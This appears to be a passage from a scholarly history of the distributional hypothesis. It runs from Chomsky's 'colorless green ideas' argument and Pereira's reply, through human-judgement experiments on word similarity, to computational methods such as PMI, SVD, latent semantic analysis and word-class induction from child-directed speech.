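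Weaver saw that a computer could not store every possible phrase with its translation. He had worked out earlier that a vocabulary of 2,000 words allows four million two-word combinations. By the same arithmetic, if the context is five words on each side of the target word (N = 5), there are about 2 × 10³⁶ possible eleven-word combinations. He hoped for a more efficient way to use the context, and called for "statistical semantic studies" as a first step.

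Weaver's proposal in effect applies the distributional hypothesis to the senses of a single word, because it relies on different senses having different neighbouring words. It also assumes that someone has already listed the senses.

### Colorless green ideas

Noam Chomsky, Harris's doctoral student, denied that statistics could explain what makes a sentence grammatical. In *Syntactic Structures*, Chomsky (1957) treated a grammar as a device that generates all the grammatical sentences of a language and none of the ungrammatical ones. He assumed that speakers can identify the clear cases. He argued that "grammatical" can't mean "present in a corpus", because a corpus is finite and partly accidental, while speakers constantly produce and understand new sentences.

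It can't mean "meaningful" either, and Chomsky's evidence was a pair of sentences:

(1) Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.

(2) Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Both are nonsense, yet any English speaker recognises that only the first is grammatical. Chomsky added that there is no semantic reason to prefer "have you a book on modern music?" to "read you a book on modern music?", though only the first is grammatical. Firth had used nonsense sentences more than twenty years earlier, but he counted grammar as a mode of meaning, so for him the sentence about the cat's wings had grammatical meaning. Chomsky used "meaning" more narrowly and concluded that grammar is independent of it.

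The last candidate was statistical likelihood. Chomsky assumed that neither sentence, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English discourse, and inferred that any statistical model would rule out both as equally "remote" from English. But speakers read the first with normal intonation and the second as a string of unrelated words, and they learn and remember the first more easily. Similarly, someone who has never met "whale" or "of" after "I saw a fragile" knows at once that only "whale" can go there. If linguists ranked word sequences by how closely they approximate English statistically, Chomsky wrote, they would find grammatical and ungrammatical ones scattered throughout the list.

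In a footnote, Chomsky wrote that a more elaborate statistical account was not unthinkable, but that he knew of none without obvious flaws. For example, a model that checks only a fixed number of neighbouring words at a time can miss the error in "the man who ... are here" if the gap holds a phrase so long that the model never checks "man" and "are" together. Every stretch it checks may be good English, although the whole sentence is not.

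Chomsky's argument was about a theory of grammar throughout, so it does not count against the distributional hypothesis, which is about differences in meaning between words. He even expected statistical studies of how people use language to be rewarding once linguists had the grammar.

### Pereira's reply and what survives it

Pereira (2000) pointed out in *Formal grammar and information theory* that the inference from "never occurred" to "equally remote" depends on an unstated assumption. It holds if a model's probabilities are the relative frequencies in its corpus, so that anything unseen gets zero. Statisticians already knew how to avoid these zeros. In 1953 I. J. Good had published a method, due to Alan Turing and himself, that reserves some probability for unseen events.

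Pereira tested the two sentences on a model that predicts each word from the one before it, by way of 16 hidden classes:

p(next word | previous word) = sum over all classes c of p(c | previous word) × p(next word | c)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that "green" leads to a certain class with probability 0.7, and that this class produces "ideas" with probability 0.001. Then "ideas" has a probability of at least 0.0007 after "green", even if the corpus never contains "green ideas". With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the class model also has only about 320,000 probabilities to estimate, whereas a table of all word pairs has 100 million. A training procedure finds the classes by adjusting the probabilities step by step to fit the corpus, which in this case was newspaper text.

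The model assigned "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" a probability about 200,000 times that of its reversal. Both strings contain the same words, so the difference comes from their order. The model can distinguish the two orders because words that occur near similar words tend to share classes, which makes this a distributional answer to Chomsky's challenge. However, the result covers only one pair of sentences, and a model that looks back only one word would still miss the agreement error in "the man who ... are here".

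That failure comes from the narrow view, not from probability itself. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) traces many current doubts about language models to Chomsky's example, and replies that a model can output probabilities and still represent sentences as hierarchies of phrases. Hao (2025), in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, agrees that the claim of equal remoteness is false for most language models, but reads it more charitably, as saying that a record of past sentences can't account for new ones without a theory of how learners generalise. Pereira's classes are a small theory of that kind, so the two sides agree on this point.

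Chomsky's distinction between probability and grammaticality also still holds. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) explain that a sentence's probability depends both on how likely anyone is to express its message and on whether it is grammatical. The language model GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people write mostly about one moon. To isolate the effect of grammar, researchers have to compare two versions of a sentence that express nearly the same message.

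Hu and colleagues tested this account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Within matched pairs, differences in probability correlated with differences in how acceptable people found the sentences. Probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the pairing was ignored. Chomsky was therefore right that grammatical and ungrammatical sentences would be mixed together in a list ranked by probability, but wrong that probability gives no particular insight into grammar. Later experiments have used nonsense sentences to test language models' grammar more directly.

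### After 1957

The arguments in *Syntactic Structures* only partly explain why linguists turned away from distribution. Chomsky wanted to explain the mental structures that let people acquire and use a language, and a description of a corpus is at best a beginning for that. Pereira adds that Harris proposed no mechanism by which learners could get stable distributional information from the limited speech they hear. The statistical models of the time also failed to capture how speakers can nest sentences inside sentences without limit, and computers were too slow and small to show what better models could do with a large corpus. Pereira thinks the split owed as much to personal and ideological side-taking as to science. It was not complete at first, since Chomsky's preface to *Syntactic Structures* thanked Harris for so many ideas that Chomsky would not try to mark them individually.

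Work on distribution continued in fields that had a practical use for it, such as information retrieval, the search for documents relevant to a query. Pereira reported in 2000 that the most successful systems all ignored word order and compared how often each word occurred in the query and in the documents. This works because people tend to describe similar situations in similar words. Researchers applied the same technique to Weaver's problem by comparing the words around an ambiguous word with the words that accompany definitions or examples of each sense. If "stocks" and "bonds" occur near "bank", for instance, the word probably means a financial institution rather than the side of a river.

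Distributional ideas also survived in machine translation. Firth distrusted the mechanisation of linguistics, but he advised on some early work at the Cambridge Language Research Unit, where his student Michael Halliday also worked. *Experiments in Semantic Classification* (Sparck Jones, 1965) describes the Unit's approach to ambiguous words. Writers tend to repeat ideas within a passage, and a thesaurus groups words under headings that stand for ideas, so a program can replace each word with all its headings and look for the ones that recur. If "bank" appears under money and rivers, and "bonds" under money and chemistry, the shared heading points to the financial sense of both words. Small trials with *Roget's Thesaurus* worked only moderately well, mainly because the book omitted some words and put others under too few headings.

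Sparck Jones therefore looked for a better way to build a thesaurus, and considered using Firth's collocation. But she argued that "boy" goes with "sings" and "mountain" does not because of a physical fact about mountains, not a relation between meanings. She chose instead to define each use of a word by its synonyms, which people or dictionaries could supply, and to group the sets of synonyms by the words they shared. She also considered defining words by examples of their use, but rejected this for machine translation because she saw "no easy way of picking up similarity and dissimilarity in contexts".

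## Tests with human judges, 1965 to 2001

Rubenstein and Goodenough collected both counts of contexts and ratings of meaning in *Contextual correlates of synonymy* (1965). Harris had given neither to support his remark about "oculist", "eye-doctor" and "lawyer". Rubenstein and Goodenough cite his 1954 paper and Joos's *Description of Language Design*.

### Shared words and rated meaning

Rubenstein and Goodenough used 65 pairs of English nouns, ranging from near-synonyms to unrelated words. Fifty-one people rated each pair for similarity of meaning on a scale from 0 to 4. Separately, Rubenstein and Goodenough gathered sentences containing the nouns and calculated the proportion of words in one noun's contexts that also occurred in the other's. They repeated the comparison with several definitions of context.

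The ratings proved stable. *Distributional Measures of Semantic Distance* (Mohammad and Hirst, 2006) reports that 15 of the raters judged 36 of the pairs again two weeks later. Their old and new scores correlated at 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. When 38 other people rated 30 of the pairs for a study published in 1991, their average ratings correlated at 0.97 with those from 1965. Researchers later used the same pairs to score automatic measures of similarity.

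Words closer in meaning shared more of their contexts, as Harris had expected, but the increase was clear only among near-synonyms. Pairs of low and medium similarity differed little in how much their contexts overlapped. Rubenstein and Goodenough concluded that similarity of context reliably identifies only pairs that are very similar in meaning.

Some invented figures show why the shape matters. Suppose near-synonyms share 40 per cent of their context words, moderately similar nouns 26 per cent and unrelated nouns 24 per cent. An overlap of 40 per cent is then good evidence that two nouns are near-synonyms, but an overlap of 25 per cent is almost useless because the pair could be moderately similar or unrelated. So the experiment supports the claim that meaning and distribution correlate, but it also shows a limit on using distribution to estimate meaning. Overlap might identify "eye-doctor"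 as a near-synonym of "oculist" and still be a poor guide to whether "lawyer" or "mountain" is closer in meaning to "oculist".

The choice of nouns also meant that the experiment couldn't show whether high overlap is a sign of similarity in particular or of relatedness in general. Mohammad and Hirst point out that every close pair in the set was close because the two things were alike. The set had no pairs like "surgeon" and "scalpel", which are related without being alike. Such words may well share a good deal of context, since people mention both when they talk about operations.

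### Harper's grammatical partners

Counting every word in a sentence treats "the" and "operated" as equally good evidence about "surgeon". *Measurement of Similarity Between Nouns* (Harper, 1965) limited context to words with a direct grammatical link to the noun. Harper worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that had about 120,000 words of Russian physics articles on magnetic tape, with the grammatical links in each sentence marked.

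For each of forty Russian nouns, a program listed three kinds of partner: adjectives that described the noun, nouns that depended on it (such as "mass" in "calculation of the mass"), and nouns on which it depended (such as "method" in "method of calculation"). Each partner went on the list once, however often it occurred. The program then compared all 780 possible pairs of nouns:

similarity of A and B = number of shared partners / (frequency of A × frequency of B)

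For example, Russian has two words for "calculation", *vychislenie* and *raschet*. They occurred 62 and 90 times and shared 18 partners, so their score was 18 / (62 × 90), or about 0.0032. That was among the highest scores in the study.

Harper looked most closely at the 38 pairs that scored at least 0.001 and shared at least four partners. They included "copper" with "silver" and "depth" with "width". No judges rated these nouns. Harper had sorted them into groups by intuition beforehand, and called this only a weak form of control. Most of the high-scoring pairs fitted the groups or suggested sensible ways to merge them. For example, metals, gases, alloys and particles formed one large group, which Harper explained by saying that physicists tend to say the same things about all of them.

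One pair, "liquid" and "problem", made no sense. They shared four partners, including "certain" and "number", but phrases like "a certain liquid" and "a number of problems" reveal little about either noun. Harper called such partners "promiscuous" and proposed to discount them in future. They may also help explain the flat part of Rubenstein and Goodenough's curve, because even unrelated nouns share many words that go with almost anything.

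"Presence" and "absence" shared 12 partners and scored 0.0023, higher than "copper" and "silver" at 0.0018. Harper accepted opposites as similar words, since they behave alike in sentences, but someone who wanted a list of synonyms would count this as a mistake.

The method also missed some obvious pairs. "Formula", "expression" and "equation" formed one of Harper's groups, but none of them appears among the 38 pairs. The cause is probably the scoring rule, which divides by the product of the two nouns' frequencies. A noun that occurs four times as often doesn't have four times as many different partners, so the rule penalises common nouns heavily. "Formula" occurred 231 times and "expression" 223 times, so they needed 52 shared partners to reach 0.001, but "formula" had only 60 different partners in the whole corpus and "expression" 61. Their low score is therefore weak evidence about whether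 their distributions are similar.

### Sorting sentences with a gap

Miller and Charles (1991), in *Contextual correlates of semantic similarity*, had people compare the contexts instead. They took sentences containing one or the other of two nouns, removed the noun, and asked judges to sort the sentences by which noun belonged in the gap. If the judges made many mistakes, the contexts of the two nouns were hard to tell apart. Miller and Charles compared how often the judges made mistakes with ratings of how similar the nouns were in meaning.

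The closer two nouns were in meaning, the harder it was for judges to sort their sentences. This relationship was linear in two separate collections of sentences. The result is stronger than the one from 1965 because it also distinguishes moderately similar pairs from unrelated ones. In the 1965 study, counts of shared words barely differed between those two groups.

Sorting gives a different result because it measures a different property of contexts. Miller and Teibel distinguish the two properties in *A Proposal for Lexical Disambiguation* (1991). An investigator studies co-occurrence by holding the word constant and comparing the contexts in which it appears, and studies substitutability by holding the context constant and comparing the words that can appear in it. Sorting sentences tests substitutability, because the judge must decide which of two nouns fits a particular gap. Mistakes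 are common when both nouns would fit.

Two sets of contexts can be easy to sort even if they share most of their words. "The ___ gave the patient an injection" and "The doctor gave the ___ an injection" share "gave", "an" and "injection", but anyone could tell which gap needs "doctor" and which needs "patient". Contexts with no words in common can also be hard to sort. "Car" and "automobile" both fit "The ___ wouldn't start this morning" and "She sold her ___ to a neighbour", so a judge could only guess which noun was originally in each sentence. A count of shared words would get both cases wrong, at least with so few sentences.

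Charles and Miller (1989), in *Contexts of antonymous adjectives*, applied the sorting method to adjectives with directly opposite meanings and found their contexts easy to tell apart, in short phrases as well as whole sentences. Harper's count had made "presence" and "absence" look alike because it included only their partners and ignored the rest of the sentence. A judge who reads "Put on a coat, it's ___ outside" knows that the missing word is "cold", not "hot", although both adjectives often describe the weather. Charles and Miller argued that people learn to associate opposites because they often meet both in the same sentence, not because one can replace the other.

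The judges could sort the sentences only because they already knew what the nouns meant, and the similarity ratings drew on the same kind of knowledge. The two measurements are therefore less independent than in Rubenstein and Goodenough's experiment, where anyone could count the shared words without understanding them. The sorting results show that nouns close in meaning fit the same gaps, but not that someone who didn't know the meanings could recover them from the sentences.

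Miller and Teibel proposed a way for a computer to estimate substitutability from a corpus. To find the sense of "pen" in "the baby is in the pen", a program would replace "pen" with words related to each of its senses, such as "playpen" and "nursery", "coop" and "sty", or "prison" and "jail". It would then search a large corpus for the new sentences and choose the sense whose replacements appeared most often. They foresaw difficulty in deciding how much of the sentence to keep, because a very short context would fit every sense and a very long one would never occur in the corpus.

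Miller and Charles claimed only that their conclusion holds on average, for words of one language that belong to the same grammatical and semantic categories. Miller and Teibel add that Miller and Charles believed people learn which words are similar from how far one word can replace another. No correlation can establish this causal claim, which is a form of the strong distributional hypothesis.

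### Changing what people read

McDonald and Ramscar (2001), in *Testing the Distributional Hypothesis*, tested the causal claim by controlling the contexts in which people met a word. They used 20 rare words, ten nouns and ten verbs, that readers would probably recognise without being sure of the meaning. One was "samovar". Many people know it has something to do with hot drinks but couldn't say whether it is more like an urn, for serving tea, or a kettle, for boiling water.

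For each word they wrote two short paragraphs, each containing the word four times. Both samovar paragraphs begin with a man named Joe on holiday in an invented country, Ghazistan. In the urn version, samovars dispense tea at every table of the hotel restaurant, guests serve themselves, and Joe's samovar is elaborately crafted from earthenware. In the kettle version, the samovar is in Joe's room beside a single hob. He boils water in it each morning, it is black from years of use, and he imagines an electric one replacing it.

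McDonald and Ramscar took the key words of these paragraphs from the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words. They counted the words that occur within five words of "kettle" and ranked them by how far the counts exceeded chance. They then chose suitable words from the top of the list, such as "boiled", "blackened" and "electric", and placed them near "samovar". They did the same for "urn". They wanted to give "samovar" a small distribution resembling that of either "kettle" or "urn".

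Forty-eight readers, mostly psychology students in Edinburgh, each saw one paragraph for every rare word. They answered a question below it, such as "How similar is a samovar to an urn?", on a scale from 1 to 7. Different readers got different combinations of paragraph and question. Neither the paragraph nor the comparison word reliably affected the ratings by itself, but the combination did, which statisticians call an interaction. Readers rated a samovar as more similar to an urn after the urn paragraph than after the kettle paragraph, and as more similar to a kettle after the kettle paragraph.

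McDonald and Ramscar then gave the same paragraphs to 20 new readers, replacing each rare word with an invented one, such as "balak" for "samovar". They did this to rule out the possibility that the first readers had been reminded of things they already knew about samovars. The interaction appeared again. The table gives its F values, which compare the size of an effect with the variation around it. One column is for the test of whether the effect holds across readers, and the other is for the test of whether it holds across words. Each of the eight values would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

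| Ratings analysed | F across readers | F across words |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words, all ratings | 60.04 | 35.73 |
| Rare words the reader found unfamiliar | 59.24 | 21.61 |
| Rare words the reader found familiar | 21.55 | 30.28 |
| Invented words | 159.83 | 40.23 |

McDonald and Ramscar expected a paragraph to influence readers less if they already knew the word well. The two middle rows show an effect for both familiar and unfamiliar words, but they don't establish which effect was larger, because F values from different sets of ratings don't measure this directly.

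A computer simulation did show the expected decline. It represented each rare word by counts of its neighbours, first in the paragraphs alone and then with increasing numbers of examples from the British National Corpus added to stand for earlier experience. The paragraphs moved the word's representation towards the intended meaning in every case, but by less as more examples were added. So the neighbouring words contain enough information to produce the effect without any knowledge of tea or hotels.

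Readers may not have used the information in that way, because the paragraphs also state facts about the object. Anyone who reads that Joe boils water in a balak can work out that a balak, like a kettle, holds water and withstands heat. They can do this without knowing which words usually occur near "kettle". The invented words kept readers from using what they knew about samovars, but readers could still use what they knew about boiling water.

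McDonald and Ramscar say they varied only distributional information, but they also list three kinds of clue that context can give about an unknown word: the surrounding words, the general knowledge those words bring to mind, and the reader's picture of the situation. The kettle and urn paragraphs differ in all three. The experiment is good evidence that reading can change people's judgement of what a word means, even when they have never seen the thing it names, but much weaker evidence that co-occurrence patterns caused the change.

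A test could separate counting neighbouring words from reasoning about facts by keeping the neighbouring words and reversing the facts. A paragraph could say that nobody ever boiled water in a balak, that fire had never blackened one, and that an electric one would be absurd. A simple count of neighbours would still make "balak" more similar to "kettle", while a reader who reasoned from the facts would judge them less similar.

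The experiment also does not show how long the change lasts. The question was on the same page as the paragraph, so readers could look back at the text and answer without remembering anything about the word. McDonald and Ramscar thought the effect might well fade as the time between reading and rating increased.

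## Computing meaning from word counts, 1988 to 2012

The experiments with human judges covered a few dozen words at a time, and Harper had only 120,000 words of Russian physics to count. From the late 1980s, researchers had millions of words of machine-readable text from encyclopedias and USENET, an early internet discussion network, and computers fast enough to process them. Landauer and Dumais (1997) reported in *A Solution to Plato's Problem* that a high-end workstation with about 100 megabytes of memory could condense a table of 50,000 words by 50,000 texts to 300 columns in two to four hours.

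Most studies follow the same steps. The researcher chooses which words to represent and what to count as a context, which may be a whole text or a neighbouring word. A program then counts how often each word occurs with each context and records the counts in a table called a co-occurrence matrix, with a row for each word and a column for each context. The researcher usually reweights the counts, may reduce the number of columns, and then compares the rows.

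Part of this work began as a way to search documents. Furnas, Deerwester and colleagues (1988), in *Information Retrieval using a Singular Value Decomposition Model of Latent Semantic Structure*, condensed a table of words and documents to between 50 and 150 dimensions. Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues (1990), in *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis*, explained why matching words was not enough. Two people choose the same main keyword for a well-known object less than 20 per cent of the time. In the paper's invented example, someone searches for "IDF in computer-based information look-up". A system that matches words would miss a relevant document that uses "access" and "retrieval" instead and shares no words with the query, but would return an irrelevant document that uses "information" in another sense.

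Deerwester and colleagues treated word choice as noise. Suppose "access" and "retrieval" each occur in 100 documents, and 95 of the documents with "access" also contain "retrieval". The absence of "retrieval" from any of the other five is probably an accident, so a search for "retrieval" should find that document anyway. They used "semantic" narrowly, to mean correlations in how words appear in documents.

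### Weighting the counts

Raw counts mislead because some words occur near everything. Imagine a small corpus that yields 10,000 word-context pairs, each consisting of one occurrence of a word and one of its neighbours. "Kettle" is the word in 100 of the pairs, "boil" is the neighbour in 200, and 20 pairs combine the two. Since "boil" makes up 2 per cent of all neighbours, chance would put it in about 2 of the 100 pairs with "kettle". The two words therefore co-occur ten times more often than chance. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of that ratio:

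PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) × p(c)) ] = log [ 0.002 / (0.01 × 0.02) ] = log 10

Suppose "the" is the neighbour in 2,000 of the 10,000 pairs and also occurs 20 times with "kettle". Its raw count equals that of "boil", but chance alone predicts 20, so the ratio is 1 and the PMI is 0. Without reweighting, nearly all nouns would look alike because nearly every noun has a large count for "the".

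PMI is negative when two words co-occur less often than chance predicts, and minus infinity when they never co-occur. Such values are hard to trust. If "orchid" is the neighbour in 50 of the pairs, chance predicts only 0.5 co-occurrences with "kettle", so finding none tells us almost nothing about what "kettle" means. Researchers therefore often use positive PMI, which replaces every negative value with zero.

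PMI also overrates rare pairs. Suppose "samovar" occurs once in the corpus, next to a misspelling that also occurs once. Chance predicts 0.0001 co-occurrences, so the ratio of actual to predicted co-occurrences is 10,000, a thousand times the ratio for "kettle" and "boil". The logarithm reduces that difference, but the PMI is still four times as high, even though "samovar" and the misspelling co-occur only once, by accident, and "kettle" and "boil" co-occur 20 times.

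The harm done by rare context words depends on how the researcher compares the rows. Bullinaria and Levy (2007), in *Extracting Semantic Representations from Word Co-occurrence Statistics*, added columns in order from the most common context word to the rarest. With positive PMI and cosine similarity, results on most of their tests were still improving at 100,000 columns. When they used the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between rows instead, rare columns could make the results much worse.

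### Singular value decomposition

Reweighting does not help if two words share no contexts. The table below gives invented counts for six words in four short texts. "Car" and "automobile" never occur in the same text, perhaps because each writer chose one of them, so the cosine of their rows is 0.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| automobile | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
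| engine | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| rose | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| tulip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| petal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites a table as a sum of simpler tables, or patterns, and ranks them by how much of the original each accounts for. Each pattern has one weight for each word and one for each text, and the value of a cell in the pattern is its word's weight times its text's weight.

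This table breaks down into four patterns. One of the two strongest puts half a "car", half an "automobile" and one "engine" into both text 1 and text 2. The other does the same for the flower words in texts 3 and 4. The two weaker patterns record which word each writer happened to choose. For the vehicles, the weaker pattern adds half a "car" to text 1 and takes half away from text 2, and does the reverse for "automobile". All four patterns together add up to the original table. The two strongest give this one:

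| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| automobile | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| engine | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| rose | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| tulip | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| petal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

"Car" and "automobile" now have identical rows and a cosine of 1, because both occurred with "engine". "Car" and "rose" still have a cosine of 0. No other table built from only two patterns has a smaller sum of squared differences from the original table's cells. A program can also store just two numbers for each word, its weights in the two patterns, instead of one for every text. Researchers call these weights the word's values on two dimensions.

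Landauer and Dumais give an example with real titles, five from memoranda on human-computer interaction and four from memoranda on mathematical graph theory. "Human" and "user" never share a title, but both occur with "interface", "computer" and "system". The correlation between their rows rises from −0.38 in the raw table to 0.94 after SVD reduces the table to two dimensions. "Human" and "minors", a term from graph theory, also never share a title, but their correlation falls from −0.29 to −0.83. For the title "Graph minors: A survey", the reduced table gives the absent word "trees" a value of 0.66 and lowers "survey" from 1 to 0.42, because "survey" occurs in titles from both fields. Landauer and Dumais call this a tiny selected example. The reduction should help with other text if the patterns it discards are mostly accidents of word choice.

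### Latent semantic analysis

Landauer and Dumais used this method, latent semantic analysis (LSA), as a model of how people learn what words mean. Their corpus was an encyclopedia for young students. They took up to the first 2,000 characters of each of its 30,473 articles, about 4.6 million words in total. The table had a column for each article and a row for each of the 60,768 words that occurred in at least two articles.

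They replaced each count with the logarithm of one plus the count, then divided the result by the word's entropy, a measure of how evenly the word is spread over the articles. A word spread evenly over 1,000 articles has about ten times the entropy of a word split evenly between two, so the same count in an article gets about a tenth of the weight. They then used SVD to reduce the table to 300 dimensions. None of these steps used the order of words within an article.

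They tested the program on 80 synonym questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), which many American universities require of foreign applicants. One question asks whether "appropriately", "uniquely", "tremendously" or "decidedly" is closest in meaning to "enormously". The program chose the option whose vector had the highest cosine with that of the question word. It scored 51.5 out of 80, or 64.4 per cent, including a quarter of a point for each of six questions with words missing from the encyclopedia. Applicants from non-English-speaking countries averaged 51.6, or 64.5 per cent. The wrong options that more applicants chose also tended to have higher cosines, with a correlation of 0.44.

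The result depended heavily on the number of dimensions. After a correction for guessing, LSA scored 52.5 per cent with 300 dimensions, 13 per cent with two or three, and 16 per cent with the full table. Landauer and Dumais concluded that reducing the dimensions roughly tripled the number of words the model had learned.

They connected this to a puzzle about how children learn words. American seventh graders, aged about 12 or 13, learn the meanings of 10 to 15 new words a day. They must learn most of them from reading, because they already know nearly all the words they hear and schools teach few words directly. But in studies that test children before and after reading, they get only about one more word right for every 20 paragraphs they read. Seventh graders read about 50 paragraphs a day, so at that rate they would learn only about 2.5 words a day from reading.

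Landauer and Dumais proposed that each paragraph a child reads also improves the child's knowledge of words that are not in it. In LSA, a text about engines and brakes can move the vector for "car" without mentioning cars. To measure this effect, they replaced some occurrences of the test words with nonsense words, which let them control how often each nonsense word appeared in the training text. They separately varied the number of other texts. Scores rose with both, and each occurrence of a word raised scores more when the model was trained on more of the other texts.

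From these results they estimated that a seventh grader who learned like LSA would gain about 0.05 words that were in each paragraph and 0.15 words that were not in it. At 50 paragraphs a day, that makes 10 words a day, three quarters of them learned indirectly.

The 0.15 is a sum of tiny improvements. More than half of it comes from some 11,000 words that the simulated child has met only twice. For each of them, one more paragraph on other subjects raises the chance of a correct answer by about seven in a million. Landauer and Dumais argue that ordinary vocabulary tests miss such gains, which would explain the low figures from the reading studies. The small size of the gains also makes the theory hard to check. A direct test would have children read texts that leave out certain words, then test whether the children improve on those words anyway, but detecting the effect would take a great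 deal of reading and a very long list of words.

The simulation is good evidence that ordinary text contains enough information to support learning at about this rate. It does not show whether children extract the information in a similar way, and the daily figure is an extrapolation from 80 test words to the whole vocabulary. Landauer and Dumais distinguished the claim about text from the claim about the human mind, which they called the more radical one. They thought the brain does something with roughly the same effect as SVD, not that it carries out SVD itself. They also said that LSA had learned only how words relate to other words, a limitation that critics who tie meaning to the body soon attacked.

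### Neighbouring words and the size of the window

Other researchers used neighbouring words as columns instead of whole texts. Kevin Lund and Curt Burgess published the best-known of these models, the Hyperspace Analogue to Language (HAL), in 1996. They counted the words within ten positions of each target word in 160 million words of USENET messages, and gave nearer words more weight. HAL used no SVD, and measured similarity by the straight-line distance between vectors. These distances predicted priming, the tendency to recognise a word faster just after a related one. *Distributional Semantics: Meaning Through Culture and Interaction* (Contreras Kallens and Christiansen, 2024) reports that countries, alcoholic drinks and body parts formed separate clusters in HAL.

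In 1993 Hinrich Schütze counted sequences of four letters instead of whole words and applied SVD to the counts. This gave sensible distances between words even with fairly small corpora.

These models differed in corpus, columns, weighting and distance measure all at once, so when one scored better, it was unclear which choice was responsible. Bullinaria and Levy varied the choices systematically, using about 90 million words from the British National Corpus. Besides the TOEFL questions, they tested whether a word was closer to a related word (as "brother" is to "sister") than to ten random words. They also tested whether 530 words were closest to their own category, such as metals or fruits, and whether 1,200 words were closest to their own part of speech.

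Positive PMI with cosine similarity gave the best results on all three tests of meaning and did well on parts of speech. It scored 85 per cent on the TOEFL questions without SVD. The larger corpus explains only part of the lead over LSA, because the same method scored 72.5 per cent using the encyclopedia that Landauer and Dumais had used.

Landauer and Dumais's full table probably did much worse because its columns were texts rather than neighbouring words. If the columns are texts, "car" and "automobile" have nothing in common until SVD connects them through "engine". If the columns are neighbouring words, both rows already have a count under "engine", so the raw counts contain some of the similarity that LSA needs SVD to find. SVD can still help. In a second study in 2012, Bullinaria and Levy combined it with neighbour counts from a much larger corpus and got all 80 TOEFL questions right.

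These top scores are somewhat inflated, since Bullinaria and Levy tried many settings on the same 80 questions and reported the best. Some of the other differences between settings are too large for this to matter. Removing words such as "the" and "of", which researchers in information retrieval commonly discard as uninformative, made the results significantly worse. Vectors with only the 150 or so most frequent words as columns, most of them grammatical words, scored about 65 per cent on the TOEFL questions, as good as LSA. The kind of text also mattered, since newsgroup messages gave much worse vectors than the same amount of text from the British National Corpus.

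The size of the window affects which words count as similar. With a window of 50 words, "surgeon" and "scalpel" probably share "patient", "operation" and "incision", because they belong to the same topic. With a window of one word on each side, "surgeon" appears with words like "said" and "who", and so does "lawyer". The words that count as similar in a narrow window therefore tend to be ones that could replace each other in a sentence. Sahlgren's two lists of words similar to "knife" differ in the same way.

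Bullinaria and Levy's results fit this account where the task is clearly about replacing one word with another. Scores on parts of speech fell steeply as the window widened, and the best windows for the TOEFL questions, which ask for synonyms, were also small. Results on the other tests of meaning were less consistent. On the full corpus, one word on each side was best for sorting words into categories, but on the much smaller encyclopedia the best window was about eight words. A wide window brings in more irrelevant words, but it also collects more counts, which matter more when the corpus is small.

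### Word classes from speech to children

Harris had wanted to use distribution mainly to study grammar. From 1991, Steven Finch and Nick Chater used a computer to look for grammatical classes based on distribution. In *Bootstrapping Syntactic Categories* (Finch and Chater, 1992), they described each word by counts of its neighbours in a large, untidy corpus of English and grouped words with similar counts. The groups closely matched standard parts of speech. A similar method sorted short sequences of words into types of phrase.

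Redington, Chater and Finch (1998), in *Distributional Information*, asked whether the speech children hear is enough for them to learn word classes from distribution. Some linguists thought it obviously was, because they define word classes by distribution. But a linguist can ask speakers whether a sentence is acceptable and already knows the classes of the other words in it, while a child has only a messy sample of speech and no classes to start from.

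The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 1984 that distribution would not help a child learn language. Pinker wrote that facts about which words stand next to each other are easy to observe but in general linguistically irrelevant. They would also mislead children. A child who heard "John eats meat", "John eats slowly" and "the meat is good" might conclude that "the slowly is good" is English. Redington and colleagues replied that only a very naive learner would draw conclusions from single sentences, and that the rest of his argument had to be tested on real speech.

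Redington and colleagues used 2.5 million words of adult speech from CHILDES, a collection of recordings of children and the people around them, mostly at home. For each of the 1,000 most frequent words, a program counted how often each of the 150 most frequent words occurred in four positions: one and two places before it, and one and two places after it. This gave each word a vector of 600 numbers. The program compared the vectors by rank correlation, which uses only the order of the counts, so that a few very large counts would not dominate the comparison. It then repeatedly merged the two most similar words or groups, stopping at a level of similarity the researchers chose by hand. Twelve of the resulting groups contained 910 of the 1,000 words.

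They scored the grouping for accuracy and completeness. Accuracy is the share of word pairs grouped together by the program that belong to the same class in a standard word list. Completeness is the share of same-class pairs that the program grouped together. The figures in brackets are for random groups of the same sizes.

| Class | Words | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 407 | 0.90 (0.43) | 0.53 (0.14) |
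| Verbs | 239 | 0.72 (0.25) | 0.24 (0.14) |
| Adjectives | 81 | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.45 (0.16) |
| Prepositions | 21 | 0.33 (0.03) | 0.53 (0.16) |
| Pronouns | 52 | 0.25 (0.06) | 0.24 (0.14) |
| Adverbs | 60 | 0.17 (0.07) | 0.18 (0.16) |
| All classes | 956 | 0.72 (0.27) | 0.47 (0.17) |

Verbs have low completeness mainly because the program split them into three groups, one containing forms like "going" and "eating". Nouns and verbs did best overall because they tend to occur beside a few very common words, such as "the" or "to". Those common words have thousands of different neighbours and no clear profile. Children also learn nouns first and then verbs, but this is weak evidence that they use distribution. Redington and colleagues point out that children who learned from meaning would probably follow the same order, since it is easier to see what a noun refers to.

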